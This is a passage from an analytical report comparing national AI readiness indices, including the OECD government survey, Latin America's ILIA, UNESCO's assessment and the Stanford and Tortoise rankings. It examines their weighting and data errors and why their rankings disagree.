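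These figures count the governments that use AI somewhere but don't measure how much they use it. One chatbot would seem to be enough for a government to count as using AI in public services. The OECD describes a proliferation of pilots with little potential to grow. The figures also stop at the end of 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since then, so both the number of governments using it and the extent of their use are probably higher now.

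### How far to trust officials' answers

Officials know things that outside researchers would struggle to find. South Korea's administration, for example, has an AI system that drafts requests for proposals, the documents ministries use to invite companies to bid for contracts. The OECD reports that the system cut preparation time by 70%. Because it is used inside government offices, a foreigner looking for published strategies could easily miss it. A questionnaire could also help with secretive governments such as China's, if they answered candidly.

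The questionnaire also covers the skills of civil servants, a part of human capital that the other indices mostly overlook. Of the 36 governments, 32 had some training for public servants, but only 13 offered training on using AI in public services.

An obvious objection to the index is that governments assess themselves. The OECD describes it as a tool for setting priorities and comparing national strategies, so a digital minister has good reason to want a high score. Many questions are also open to interpretation, so two governments with the same half-finished pilot could honestly give different answers about whether they use AI in policymaking.

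The survey answers suggest that any overstatement by governments was limited, since officials who wanted only to look good would have said yes more often. Thirty governments did not report an open register of algorithms, and 25 did not report audits of AI systems after deployment. Canada, Mexico and Switzerland had no strategy for AI in government during the period, although nearly all the others did. Overstatement is more likely where outsiders could not check the answer, as with the use of AI inside a ministry.

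OECD staff validate the data. They can confirm that a strategy or a public register exists by following a link, but would find it much harder to confirm that AI has influenced a policy decision. Delegates from member governments also commented on the OECD working paper presenting the results, and the Public Governance Committee, on which those governments sit, approved it in February 2026. Delegates can be relied on to object to an error that lowers their country's score, but have little reason to point out one that raises it.

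Self-reporting also depends on governments taking part. Every percentage in the *Digital Government Outlook* leaves out the United States, the OECD's largest economy, and Germany, Europe's largest. This barely affects the figures for common practices. If both countries use AI somewhere in government, as they surely do, the share would be 37 of 38 instead of 35 of 36. The gap matters more for rarer practices, such as keeping an open register of algorithms. Six of 36 governments (17%) have one, but the figure for all 38 members could be anywhere from 16% to 21%. A larger loss is that the index has no score for Germany or the United States, so readers cannot use it to compare other countries with them. An index compiled by outsiders can score governments that do not take part.

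### Strategies without audits

Digital Watch's *OECD says governments need stronger delivery capacity for digital transformation* reports that governments do better on strategy and policy frameworks than on implementation and monitoring. The survey answers about AI show the same pattern.

| What governments had in place | Countries (of 36) |
|---|---|
| At least one guardrail, meaning a rule or guideline on using AI | 36 |
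| Strategy for AI in government | 33 |
| Funding for AI | 32 |
| Body responsible for governing AI in the public sector | 30 |
| Central support for buying AI | 21 |
| Involvement of service users | 15 |
| Compulsory risk assessment before deployment | 14 |
| Internal review committees | 12 |
| Audits after deployment | 11 |
| Formal standard for algorithmic transparency | 11 |
| Any measurement of the effects of AI uses | 10 |
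| Feedback or complaint mechanism for citizens | 8 |
| Open register of algorithms | 6 |

The items near the top of the table are mostly things a central office can write, announce or set up, while those further down require ministries to do something repeatedly and sometimes to receive unfavourable findings. The perfect result in the first row partly reflects general law, since the OECD counts the European Union's data protection regulation among the sources of these guardrails. An EU member state could be bound by that regulation without having written anything about AI.

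Half of the governments surveyed say they consider evidence of possible savings or efficiency gains when deciding whether to adopt AI, yet only 10 measure any effect of the AI they use. Most of them therefore cannot know whether the expected gains arrived. Other digital projects have the same problem. *OECD calls for stronger impact orientation in digital government strategies*, published by AOC, a Catalan public body for digital administration, reports that only one country in four systematically checks whether finished digital projects delivered the promised results.

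Timing and differences in risk could explain part of the gap. A government has to set goals before it can audit results, and many strategies are recent. Some governments told the OECD that they were still developing such controls, partly to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Most of the Act's provisions did not yet apply during the survey period. Not every use of AI needs an audit. The OECD recommends matching controls to the risk, and a tool that summarises meetings needs fewer controls than one that helps decide who gets a benefit.

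The OECD expects European scores to rise as the Act takes effect. The rise will be progress if governments actually carry out the audits, but it will reflect European law more than each government's own initiative.

Thirty-three governments have a strategy for AI in government, but only 11 countries audit their systems after deployment. At least two thirds of the governments that would get full marks for a strategy therefore do not audit. This is a serious problem for any index that scores strategies, because having a strategy is poor evidence that a government checks what its AI is doing.

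Canada is an example of the reverse. It had no strategy for AI in government during the survey period, but its federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they introduce an automated decision system, and they publish the results. Most governments with a strategy did not require such an assessment. A desk researcher who scored only strategies would have ranked Canada below every government that had one.

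The answers also show how little a question about strategies now separates governments. For a yes-or-no question, the variance across countries is

p × (1 − p)

where p is the share that answer yes. With 33 of 36 saying yes, the variance is 0.08. For audits, with 11 of 36, it is 0.21, nearly three times as much. An index builder who gave both questions the same weight would get more information from the one about audits. It would be harder to research from outside, because a strategy is usually a public document and an audit may be an internal one. This is where asking governments has its clearest advantage over desk research.

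Even a rule that requires audits is a formal arrangement. Tran looked for evidence that public institutions in the United States, China and France correct their mistakes with AI, and found many documents on mandates and procedures but few records of a particular complaint leading to a particular change. A questionnaire could ask for such records by having officials name one AI system they altered or withdrew because of an audit and say what they changed.

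## Latin America's regional index and UNESCO's assessment without ranks

The OECD asks all its members, most of them rich, the same questions. Two other instruments focus more closely on the countries they assess. The Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA, from its Spanish initials) ranks only countries in Latin America and the Caribbean and draws on experts who live there. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, uses its Readiness Assessment Methodology to report on one country at a time, without ranking them.

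### An index from the region

Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) prepares ILIA with the UN's regional economic commission, ECLAC, and the European Union helps fund it. The third edition came out on 3 October 2025 and covers 19 countries (ECLAC, *ILIA 2025*, 2025). *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2026) sets out the method and the results for each country.

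An advisory committee of 70 people from 18 countries helps to find and check the data. For example, the team asked committee members about local research centres and gave them ten days to comment on a draft.

ILIA also uses regional sources, such as records from a Latin American network of academic computing centres. In 2023 Oxford Insights counted only supercomputers on the Top500 list, which includes none from most Latin American countries. The regional records include a cluster in Rosario, Argentina, built partly from desktop processors, and two graphics cards at a public university in Bolivia. The two cards can do 28 trillion calculations a second, compared with about 43,000 trillion for Pégaso, a supercomputer owned by the Brazilian oil company Petrobras. A global list would miss the cards, even though they matter to a Bolivian researcher.

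ILIA has more than 100 indicators in nine dimensions and three pillars. ILIA itself calls the pillars "dimensions" and the indicators "sub-indicators". The shares below follow from the published weights.

| Pillar | Dimension | Share of the total | Argentina | Regional average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enabling factors (40%) | Infrastructure | 18% | 52.17 | 45.95 |
| | Data | 10% | 58.57 | 47.73 |
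| | Human talent | 12% | 40.59 | 37.32 |
| Research, development and adoption (35%) | Research | 14% | 43.02 | 35.80 |
| | Innovation and development | 10.5% | 47.11 | 31.13 |
| | Adoption | 10.5% | 49.57 | 50.29 |
| Governance (25%) | Vision and institutions | 12.5% | 69.91 | 37.51 |
| | International links | 5% | 75.00 | 64.47 |
| | Regulation | 7.5% | 55.97 | 53.06 |

Argentina's total is the weighted average of its three pillar scores:

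0.40 × 50.30 + 0.35 × 46.21 + 0.25 × 66.74 = 52.98

The three pillars closely resemble the three parts of Chile's 2021 AI policy, so the index partly measures the region by a Chilean standard. Chile also ranks first. This does not prove bias, and an error in the 2024 edition, described below, lowered Chile's score.

ILIA measures adoption more directly than most readiness indices. Official statistics on AI use are scarce, so Soto and colleagues count visits to AI websites and the use of AI apps on phones. They acknowledge that this method can miss AI built into other products or used inside an organisation, which presumably includes much of what ministries do. Government has its own group of indicators within the adoption dimension, but this carries only

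0.35 × 0.30 × 0.25 = 2.6%

of the total, down from 4.2% in 2024. Much of it seems to concern digital government in general. A reader interested in public services will learn little from the total score.

### The 2025 results

ILIA sorts countries into three groups. Those scoring above 60 are "pioneers", those from 35 to 60 "adopters" and those below 35 "explorers". The pioneers are Chile, Brazil and Uruguay, in that order. Colombia, Costa Rica and Argentina come next, and Venezuela is last with 24.65. The regional average is 42.98.

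Soto and colleagues summarise governance as a lot of planning and little action. Nine countries have a national AI strategy, but only a few have given it a budget, a plan for carrying it out or measures of its effect. Most countries that use AI to deal with citizens use it for informational chatbots, and eight have no recorded case of AI in public participation.

Skills are just as uneven. The average score is 61 for basic AI literacy, 30 for professional training and 13 for advanced talent. Six countries now teach AI in schools, up from two, but 11 have no doctoral programme in it. Brazil has more than 90% of the region's high-performance computing.

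People in the region use AI more than these figures might suggest. ECLAC's *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index ILIA 2025* (2025) puts the region's share of global visits to AI websites at 14%, which is higher than its share of internet users. Peru, ranked 7th overall, had the most visits per internet user in April 2025, with six compared with just over three for the region. The 19 countries receive only 1.12% of the world's investment in AI, though they produce 6.6% of the world's economic output.

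### How far to trust the scores

Argentina's score rose slightly between 2024 and 2025, from 52.63 to 52.98, while its rank fell from 4th to 6th. Soto and colleagues warn that the two years are not directly comparable because the team changed the indicators, but they attribute the fall mainly to faster progress in other countries. They may be right, but the new method also had a large effect on Argentina's scores. Its adoption score dropped from 73 to 50 after the team added web traffic and generative AI to a dimension that had covered only industry and government, and a drop that large surely does not reflect a real decline in AI use within a year.

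The team also found mistakes in the 2024 edition, mostly from copying spreadsheet cells by hand. In one column, a shifted cell divided Colombia's count of billion-dollar start-ups by Chile's population, and Chile's count by another country's, so Chile got 4 points on that indicator instead of 100. Correcting all the errors lowered Brazil's total by 5 points and the regional average by almost 3, but barely changed the ranking. Only Bolivia fell, from 16th to 18th, behind Guatemala and El Salvador. The correction also seems to contain an error, since the revised table gives Uruguay 53 points for billion-dollar start-ups but lists none in the country. Few index publishers describe their mistakes in this much detail, and readers can find the apparent error in Uruguay's score only because the team published its calculations.

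Estimates for missing data are a larger worry. For many indicators, the team predicts the missing figure from related ones by regression, repeats the calculation several times and keeps a value that looks stable. The choice of related figures is sometimes odd, as when the team estimated missing English proficiency scores from a country's population.

Another method fills a missing value with the one from the country closest in income per person. For Venezuela, the team used an income of $15,944, labelled as 2023, which appears to be the World Bank's last figure, from 2014, before most of the economy collapsed. At that income, Venezuela would be richer than Mexico and closest to Costa Rica, so any gap filled this way would make Venezuela look better prepared than it is.

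Venezuela also ranks 3rd in the region on AI adoption in industry, although it has the fewest visits to AI websites per internet user. The industry ranking is based partly on the share of medium- and high-technology manufacturing, which does not measure whether factories use AI. The country profile nevertheless reports above-average use of AI in industry, but says a few pages later that businesses have hardly integrated it.

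A strategy is still hard to score when local experts are involved. One part of Argentina's profile describes its national AI strategy as in force, while another describes it as needing to be updated and put into force. The country still scores 70 on vision and institutions, almost twice the average.

### UNESCO's country reports

UNESCO designed its assessment to help governments carry out the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which its member states adopted in 2021. Once a government agrees to take part, an independent expert or research institute gathers the evidence with a national team of officials, academics, companies and civil society groups. In Honduras, an outside expert and a local consultant worked with UNESCO staff and finished their consultations in March 2026, after meetings in Tegucigalpa and San Pedro Sula.

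The questions in UNESCO's assessment cover law and regulation, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology and infrastructure. Some ask for figures, such as the share of people online. Others need a written answer, for example on how the government buys AI systems or whether the public trusts them. The resulting report describes the country's gaps and recommends what to do about them. By 2025 roughly 70 countries were taking part, though many had not finished.

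Chile completed its assessment early, in 2023. In May 2024 its government issued an updated national AI policy and sent Congress a bill to regulate AI systems according to their risk. UNESCO presented both as following its recommendations. The assessment probably helped, since it gave officials a list of gaps and a reason to consult people about them. But Chile already had an AI policy, and the bill's risk levels resemble those in the European Union's AI Act, so the government might well have done something similar without UNESCO.

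Because UNESCO's assessment does not rank countries, officials cannot announce a rise of ten places, and they have less reason to publish a document just to gain points. They can also ignore the report more easily, because no newspaper will report that the country has fallen behind its neighbour. Officials who take part in the assessment know where the problems are and are more likely to accept recommendations they helped to write, but they may also soften the criticism.

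### The "epistemic readiness gap"

Even a regional index can overlook what matters locally. *The epistemic readiness gap*, a 2026 article in the journal *AI & Society*, argues that ILIA measures networks, skills and formal rules much better than it measures whose knowledge and language count when a country adopts AI. As OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary by an AI company, describes the study, its authors reclassified ILIA's indicators by hand to see how well they covered five subjects:

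- diversity of languages and forms of knowledge;
- people's real influence over decisions about AI;
- their ability to understand and contest those decisions;
- communities' control over data about them;
- the quality of trust in AI, judged by people's dealings with it.

The paper proposes adding indicators on all five. It argues that governments can more easily neglect what an index leaves out, and that this matters especially in a region with a colonial history and a lot of foreign technology.

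ILIA does not leave language out entirely. The only source for its data dimension, the Global Data Barometer, has an item on language coverage. It is one of 14 items in one of three equally weighted parts, so its share of ILIA's total is about

0.40 × 0.25 × 1/3 × 1/14 = 0.24%

English proficiency, by contrast, is a separate indicator. Another indicator counts enrolments in 100 AI courses on the teaching platform Coursera, of which three have Spanish titles and none has a Portuguese title. The criticism is therefore largely fair on language. Fixing the problem depends as much on how indicators are weighted as on adding new ones, because a new measure among more than a hundred could have as little effect on the average as this one does.

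Language is probably the easiest of the five subjects to measure. CHIA, a Cambridge research centre, reports on an open index that scores languages, rather than countries, on their readiness for AI. According to the index, 597 languages in Africa and Asia have solid data foundations but fewer than three AI models each. For public services, an index could record the share of a population that can use a government's AI tools in their own language. The publisher would have to decide how to treat people who speak two languages. In Paraguay, where many people speak both Guaraní and Spanish, a Spanish-only chatbot could score high or low depending on that choice.

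ILIA already gives about 3% of its total score to society's involvement, but influence is harder to measure because a consultation can take place without changing anything. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) proposes an index of AI providers based on verifiable evidence that affected people can influence a system's goals, safeguards and use. Researchers could look for similar evidence from governments, such as a published reply to a consultation that lists what changed.

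To assess contestation, a researcher can check whether citizens have somewhere to complain, which only eight of the 36 governments in the OECD's survey offered. The number of decisions reversed would be more informative, but a low number could mean either that the system makes few mistakes or that nobody can get them corrected.

An indicator of community control could record whether the law lets an indigenous community refuse the use of its data. Researchers would need case studies to establish whether officials respect a refusal. A high level of trust in an AI service is good only if the service deserves it, so a survey of trust would have to go alongside tests of the service itself. Few governments publish such tests.

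### Local fit against comparability

All these additions would help ILIA describe Latin America better but make it harder to compare with anything else. Measuring services in Guaraní or Quechua is informative for Paraguay or Peru but not useful for Denmark. A global publisher could ask about minority languages in general instead, but the answers would depend on how each country defines a minority and would lose much of the local detail.

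An assessment fitted to one country is most useful when its government has to decide what to do. A ministry in Honduras needs to know which law is missing, which office could draft it and which groups would object. UNESCO's consultations can provide these details, which are missing from a score of 40 on regulation. Local experts can also correct errors in global sources, such as a misread document or an omitted computer.

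Common measures that extend beyond the region also help governments avoid mistaking a regional lead for a global one. ILIA rescales most indicators between the lowest and highest of its 19 countries, so a score of 100 means best in the region. Soto and colleagues report that none of the 19 exceeds the world average for AI investment relative to income, yet the region's leader on such an indicator would still score 100. A Chilean minister who saw only ILIA could conclude that the country had little left to do, but a comparison with Estonia or South Korea might show otherwise. Outsiders also need common measures to check a government's account of itself, particularly where officials help to write the assessment.

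Publishers can combine a ranked index with an unranked assessment. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) argues that global indices undervalue Latin America and proposes an adaptive scorecard with a universal core and additional modules that fit a country's circumstances. The core would allow comparison between Chile and Estonia, and a module could cover services in indigenous languages. The modules would have to stay outside the ranking, because adding them to the total would give countries scores that measured different things.

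## How far the indices agree, and why

India ranks 27th in Oxford Insights' 2025 index but third in Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool. Telecomlive's *India’s AI ambition risks outrunning its readiness* attributes the lower rank to middling governance and public-sector capability, and the higher to strengths in talent, research and start-ups. This is fair, but India's large population also explains much of the difference.

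### Two rankings of national AI industries

*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) defines vibrancy as the level of AI activity, development and impact in a country. It compares 36 countries on 42 indicators in eight pillars. Unlike the IMF's indicators, nearly all of these are specific to AI, such as those for AI research papers, patents, notable models, private investment and job postings.

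Four senior members of the Stanford team set the default weights. Each gave every pillar and indicator a weight from 0 to 10, and the tool uses the median. Research and development gets 28.6% of the total, the economy 22.9%, infrastructure 17.1%, and policy and governance 11.4%. Responsible AI, education and public opinion get 5.7% each, and diversity 2.9%. The weights partly reflect data quality. The team thought education was important but gave it a low weight because its indicators cover only degree programmes taught in English.

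The implicit weight of having a national AI strategy is its share of its pillar times the pillar's share of the total:

0.385 × 0.114 = 4.4%

A strategy therefore carries more weight than the number of notable AI models a country produces (3.7%) or its private investment in AI (3.6%), even in an index of AI industries.

Users can change all the weights with sliders, which is roughly what Ravallion wanted from publishers. The default weights matter when countries have similar scores. In the results for 2023, the United Kingdom came third with 27.21 points and India fourth with 25.54. The United Kingdom ranked first in the world for the number of English-language AI degree programmes and for mentions of AI in parliament. Each first place was worth 2.6 points, so together they supplied about a fifth of its score. A user who gave no weight to either measure might well rank India ahead.

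Most of the indicators are national totals, which favours large countries. India, for example, came first in citations of AI conference papers and second in AI projects on GitHub. Users can switch to per-person scores, which put Luxembourg first with 46.84 points, Singapore second and the United States third with 27.29. Fattorini and colleagues name six other countries that do especially well per person, and India is not among them. Which view is better for public services depends on the purpose. A government looking for domestic suppliers might care about the total size of the industry, while per-person scores are a better guide to how common AI skills are in the population.

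The latest edition is Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2025), *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*, which extends the data to 2024 and uses fewer indicators. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the next update is due by the end of 2026. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* (2025) gives the top scores as 78.60 for the United States, 36.95 for China and 21.59 for India, which puts India third but well behind China.

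Daily Excelsior's *India ranks 3rd in Stanford University Global AI Vibrancy tool* (2025) reports that India climbed to 3rd from 7th place in 2023, although the previous edition had ranked it 4th for that year. Stanford apparently recalculated the 2023 rankings with the new indicators, which also moved the United Kingdom from 3rd to 6th. India's four-place rise therefore at least compares two years on the same method. Oxford Insights did not provide such a recalculation in 2025.

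Tortoise Media, a British news company, publishes the other well-known ranking of this type, the Global AI Index. It covers 83 countries with 122 indicators, and Voronoi lists its three pillars as implementation, innovation and investment. The fifth edition combines a country's total AI capacity ("scale") with its capacity relative to population and economy ("intensity"), according to SecurityInformed's *Tortoise Media News*. That edition, from 2024, still seems to be the latest. WITSA (2026), an alliance of technology industry associations, publishes an unrelated "Global AI Index 2026".

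Rankings of AI industries can put countries in the same order but differ on the gaps between them. *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026) reports on a Chinese index of AI innovation in 46 countries, produced by a state research institute with Peking University. Like Stanford's index, it ranks the United States first and China second. But for 2024 it puts China 20 points behind, while Stanford's puts it almost 42 behind. Both indices run to 100, so a reader could easily take these as two measurements of the same gap.

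### Where the four inputs go

Innovation, data, infrastructure and human capital appear in most of the indices, but in different places and with very different weights. The table gives each input's share of the total score where it can be worked out. The figures for Oxford Insights in 2025 assume that the parts of each pillar count equally.

| Index | Innovation | Data | Infrastructure | Human capital |
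|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Insights, 2023 and 2024 | 11% | 22% | 11% | 11% |
| Oxford Insights, 2025 | About 8%, as maturity of the AI industry | About 8% | About 17% | About 8% |
| IMF | 12.5%, plus 12.5% for economic integration | None | 25% | 25%, including labour market policies |
| OECD.AI Index | Separate component | Within infrastructure | Separate component | Separate component |
| ILIA | 24.5% | 10% | 18% | 12% |
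| Stanford, 2024 edition | 29% | 1%, as datasets for AI models | 17% | 13%, partly within the economy pillar |
| Tortoise | Research and development | No group of its own | One of its groups | One of its groups, as talent |

The largest difference is in data, and WITSA's new index is unusual in giving it a whole pillar.

Two indices can also use the same name for inputs that measure different things. Oxford Insights measures human capital by technology graduates and programmers. The IMF includes the schooling of the whole population and how many people have social protection. Stanford relies on English-language degree programmes and LinkedIn profiles. Its focus on programmes in English probably helps India, where much higher education is in that language.

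Measures of infrastructure vary just as much. The IMF's index counts landlines, while Stanford's bases 4.6% of its total score on exports of semiconductor parts. That trade category covers light-sensitive devices, which normally include solar cells, so a country could gain points for AI infrastructure by exporting solar equipment.

### Levy Yeyati's comparison

The Argentine economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati published the most detailed comparison of the indices' results in November 2025. He started with five indices: those from Oxford Insights, the IMF, Stanford and Tortoise, and the OECD's Going Digital Toolkit. The toolkit covers digital transformation in general and is separate from the OECD.AI Index. He then added two indices of AI governance.

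Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025) built the AGILE Index on the principle that a country's governance of AI should match its level of development. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* scores 40 countries on 43 indicators and ranks China first and the United States second. The Global Index on Responsible AI covers 138 countries and starts from human rights. Puerta Pereira notes that it measures stated commitments and policies rather than deployment of AI.

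Levy Yeyati calculated the correlation between the scores of each pair of indices. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 that they have no linear relationship. The average correlation was 0.47 for the first five indices and 0.33 for all seven. The revised version, which the Inter-American Development Bank published in March 2026, reports the same averages.

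He concludes that the rankings "often disagree as much as they agree", but correlations of this size mean somewhat more agreement than that. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the chance that two indices put a random pair of countries in the same order is

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

where r is the correlation. For 0.47 this gives 66%, and for 0.33 it gives 61%. Real scores only roughly follow a bell curve, but two indices that disagreed as often as they agreed would have a correlation of about 0.

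Indices that measure similar things agree closely. The Oxford Insights and IMF indices, which both measure the conditions for using AI, correlate at 0.93. The Stanford and Tortoise indices, which both measure AI industries, correlate at 0.88. The other eight pairs among the five indices average about 0.36, and the lowest, Tortoise with Going Digital, is 0.05. Most of the disagreement is therefore between indices designed to measure different things, and an average over all the pairs depends heavily on which indices it includes.

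The 0.88 correlation may slightly overstate how far the two indices agree. Levy Yeyati correlated raw scores, and the United States and China are far ahead of every other country on both industry rankings. Two extreme cases can produce a high correlation even if the indices agree much less about the remaining countries. Correlating ranks instead would reduce this problem.

### India's 61 places

Levy Yeyati also took each country's best and worst rank across the indices and calculated the gap. It was 61 places for India, 31 for China, 30 for Estonia, 12 for the United Kingdom and 4 for the United States. His ranks for India and Estonia were as follows:

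| Index | Countries, by his count | India | Estonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 36 | 4 | 32 |
| Tortoise | 83 | 10 | 32 |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | 138 | 25 | 6 |
| Oxford Insights | 183 | 45 | 21 |
| IMF | 191 | 65 | 5 |
| OECD Going Digital | 44 | 25 | 2 |
| AGILE | 40 | 34 | Not covered |

India's gap of 61 places is between 4th of 36 countries in Stanford's index and 65th of 191 in the IMF's. But the IMF scored 174 economies, and press reports put India 72nd. With either IMF rank, the gap depends partly on the length of the lists, because a country cannot rank below 36th in Stanford's.

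The Stanford and AGILE rankings differ sharply on India, which is near the top of Stanford's 36 countries and near the bottom of AGILE's 40. Zeng and colleagues class India as a "Foundation Seeker", with fairly low scores on all four AGILE pillars and particular weaknesses in AI development and in governance instruments, such as laws and strategies.

Comparing two countries directly avoids the problem of list length. Of the six indices that cover both India and Estonia, only Stanford and Tortoise count totals, and only those two put India ahead. India has about a thousand times as many people as Estonia and far more AI researchers and companies, while Estonia has better-connected citizens and better online services.

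Even the IMF and Oxford Insights indices, which have a correlation of 0.93, rank some countries differently. India is 20 places lower in the IMF index than in the Oxford Insights index, and Estonia is 16 places higher.

### Errors in the data

Some of the study's other figures need more caution. For a chart comparing Latin America with the rest of the world, a note gives the number of countries behind each average. Most of the numbers are impossible:

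| Index | Countries in the note | Half of that | Countries the index covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Insights | 364 | 182 | 183, by his count |
| IMF | 308 | 154 | 174 |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | 274 | 137 | 138 |
| OECD Going Digital | 88 | 44 | 44 |
| AGILE | 78 | 39 | 40 |
| Tortoise | 117 | 58.5 | 83 |

The note for Oxford Insights includes 58 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean, but the region has only 33. Nearly every country seems to appear twice in the totals for every index except Tortoise. Levy Yeyati mentions "repeated entries for robustness" for Going Digital, but repeating a row does not make a result more robust.

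If every country appears exactly twice, averages and correlations stay the same, but tests of statistical significance become unreliable. The software counts each copy as a separate observation, which makes the margins of error too small by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. Levy Yeyati finds that Latin American countries score 6.4 points lower on the IMF's index than others with similar incomes, with a p-value of 0.012. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if there were no real one. If that calculation used doubled data, the correct p-value would be about 0.08, which most researchers would not call significant.

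The results for the Global Index on Responsible AI are harder to explain. Levy Yeyati writes that this index barely correlates with the others, and that its correlation with Stanford's is −0.44. Yet in his appendix, its governance component correlates at 0.79 with Oxford Insights' governance dimension and at 0.78 with the IMF's regulation pillar, and its national capacities component correlates at 0.83 with Oxford Insights' digital capacity. It would be strange for the overall index to be almost unrelated to indices whose components match its own so well. One possible cause is that two columns of the spreadsheet listed the countries in different orders, which would push a correlation towards zero. Whatever the cause, the average of 0.33 rests partly on these figures, so it is less trustworthy than the 0.93.

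Levy Yeyati also makes some smaller errors. He writes that Stanford's tool includes no Latin American countries, but it covers Brazil and Mexico. He suggests that AGILE shows Latin America more favourably, although in his own figures the region scores 58 points against 77 elsewhere, the widest gap of the six indices in the chart. He dates his Oxford Insights scores to 2023, but China's 23rd place is from 2024. These errors don't change the basic finding that industry rankings and readiness rankings order countries differently.

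### Scores and national income

Levy Yeyati calls the correlation between income per person and the individual indices "mostly rather weak" and concludes that higher income is not necessarily a precondition for AI readiness. The table he cites covers only the innovation parts of six indices. Three of its correlations are low, from 0.01 for Stanford to 0.37 for Tortoise, but three are not weak, at 0.59 for Oxford Insights and 0.70 for both the IMF and AGILE.

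His regressions on the total scores suggest the opposite. They estimate how a country's score changes with the log of its income per person, controlling for whether the country is in Latin America.

| Index | Points gained when income doubles | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| IMF | 4.7 | 43% |
| Oxford Insights | 4.9 | 39% |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | 5.6 | 36% |
| AGILE | 2.2 | 33% |
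| OECD Going Digital | 2.7 | 23% |
| Tortoise | 2.6 | 18% |
| Stanford | 1.0 | 3% |

Income is a statistically significant predictor of every index except Stanford's, and the note under the regressions describes the relationship as strong. AGILE's result could be borderline because of the doubled rows, but the links for Oxford Insights and the IMF are much too clear for the doubling to matter. So richer countries score higher on readiness. Income may not be a precondition, since some poorer countries do well, but the low correlations in the first table are poor evidence for that.

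Income is also a narrow measure of development. A country that grew rich on oil may lack the schools and institutions that usually go with a high income. Mandon's measure of economic complexity explained up to 79% of the variance in IMF scores.

Some parts of an index do not rise with wealth. On AGILE, high-income countries average 48 points for AI development and middle-income countries average 24. But on the governance environment, middle-income countries score slightly higher, at 72 to 71. Zeng and colleagues attribute this partly to middle-income countries' lower exposure to AI risks. A country may have few recorded AI incidents because it manages AI well, or because it has little AI and few journalists reporting on it.

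### Why short lists correlate less

Some of the low correlations have a purely statistical cause. Oxford Insights and the IMF cover almost the whole world, while Stanford covers 36 countries, chosen mainly because data on them are plentiful. Of those 36, only India is a lower-middle-income country, and none is low-income. Leaving most of the poorer countries out of a comparison lowers the correlation even if the relationship between the two indices is unchanged, an effect called range restriction.

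On a graph with one index on each axis, the world's countries form a long, narrow band, because the differences between rich and poor countries are much larger than the disagreements between the indices. Cutting off the poor end shortens the band but leaves it just as wide. The remaining countries look more like a round cloud, which is what a low correlation looks like. The size of the effect is

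r′ = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

Here r is the correlation across all countries, r′ the correlation in the smaller group, and u the spread of scores in the smaller group divided by the spread in the whole. By spread, the formula means the standard deviation, and it assumes a straight-line relationship with the same scatter everywhere. If the spread shrinks to 0.4 of its size, a correlation of 0.93 becomes

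0.4 × 0.93 / √(1 − 0.865 + 0.16 × 0.865) = 0.71

Two indices that correlate almost perfectly across the world can therefore show only a moderate correlation among rich countries. Levy Yeyati warns that correlations from samples of different sizes are not directly comparable, and lists country coverage as a possible cause of the low figures, but he still averages them all into one number.

Range restriction cannot fully explain why the IMF's index and Stanford's correlate at only 0.32. For the formula to reduce 0.93 to 0.32, the spread of IMF scores among Stanford's countries would have to be 13% of the worldwide spread, but those countries range from India to Singapore and vary much more than that. Chance does not fully explain the gap either, because with 36 countries, a measured correlation of 0.32 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.59, which is still below 0.71. The rest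 of the difference presumably comes from what the two indices measure, above all from Stanford's use of national totals.

### What a correlation of 0.93 means

The Oxford Insights and IMF indices may agree because both measure readiness for AI, or because both measure general development, which any index based on schooling, networks and good government would reflect.

The two indices share some of their data, so they are not independent. Both use measures of government effectiveness, online public services, research spending, mobile subscriptions, internet access, science and engineering graduates, and women among those graduates. These seven measures made up about 29% of the IMF's score and 17% of Oxford Insights' score in 2023. The real overlap is probably larger, since some of Oxford Insights' other indicators are indices built from similar figures.

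The correlations between individual parts are also telling. Oxford Insights and the IMF correlate at 0.92 on infrastructure, 0.85 on governance, 0.78 on human capital and 0.75 on innovation. All four are lower than the 0.93 for the totals. This happens when the different parts of an index also rise and fall together. Take two simplified indices, each with four equally varied pillars. Suppose that matching pillars correlate at 0.825, the average of those four figures, and that any two different pillars correlate at 0.7. There are 4 matching pairs and 12 others, so the totals correlate at

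(4 × 0.825 + 12 × 0.7) / (4 + 12 × 0.7) = 0.94

If different pillars were unrelated, the same calculation would give only 0.825. The extra agreement comes from a common element, naturally called general development, that makes a country with good broadband also likely to have good schools and good laws. Adding up the pillars cancels out some of what is particular to each, so the common element makes up more of the total.

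Income alone accounts for surprisingly little of the agreement, though. Partial correlation estimates how closely two indices would still agree among countries with the same income:

(r − a × b) / √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²))

Here a and b are the correlations of the two indices with income. Levy Yeyati's regressions imply values of roughly 0.63 for Oxford Insights and 0.66 for the IMF, so the partial correlation between the indices, controlling for income, is about 0.88. If a broader measure of development explained 79% of the variance in each index, as economic complexity does for the IMF's, the same formula would give 0.67.

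The Oxford Insights and IMF indices seem to share something beyond wealth. It may be readiness for AI, but state capacity or the indicators they have in common would explain it equally well. General development probably accounts for most of the 0.93 correlation between them. A simple test would be to correlate each index with one unrelated to AI, such as the Human Development Index. If those correlations were also around 0.9, the agreement between the two indices would be weak evidence that they measure readiness for AI. Levy Yeyati does not report this test.

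The 0.93 correlation with the IMF's index was also calculated using Oxford Insights' old method. India's rank rose from the mid-40s to 27th with the 2025 redesign, and the correlation may well have changed too.

### Five explanations for the disagreement

Levy Yeyati gives five reasons why the indices diverge:

- Publishers define AI readiness differently. Some care about building new models, others about using AI in government or coping with lost jobs.
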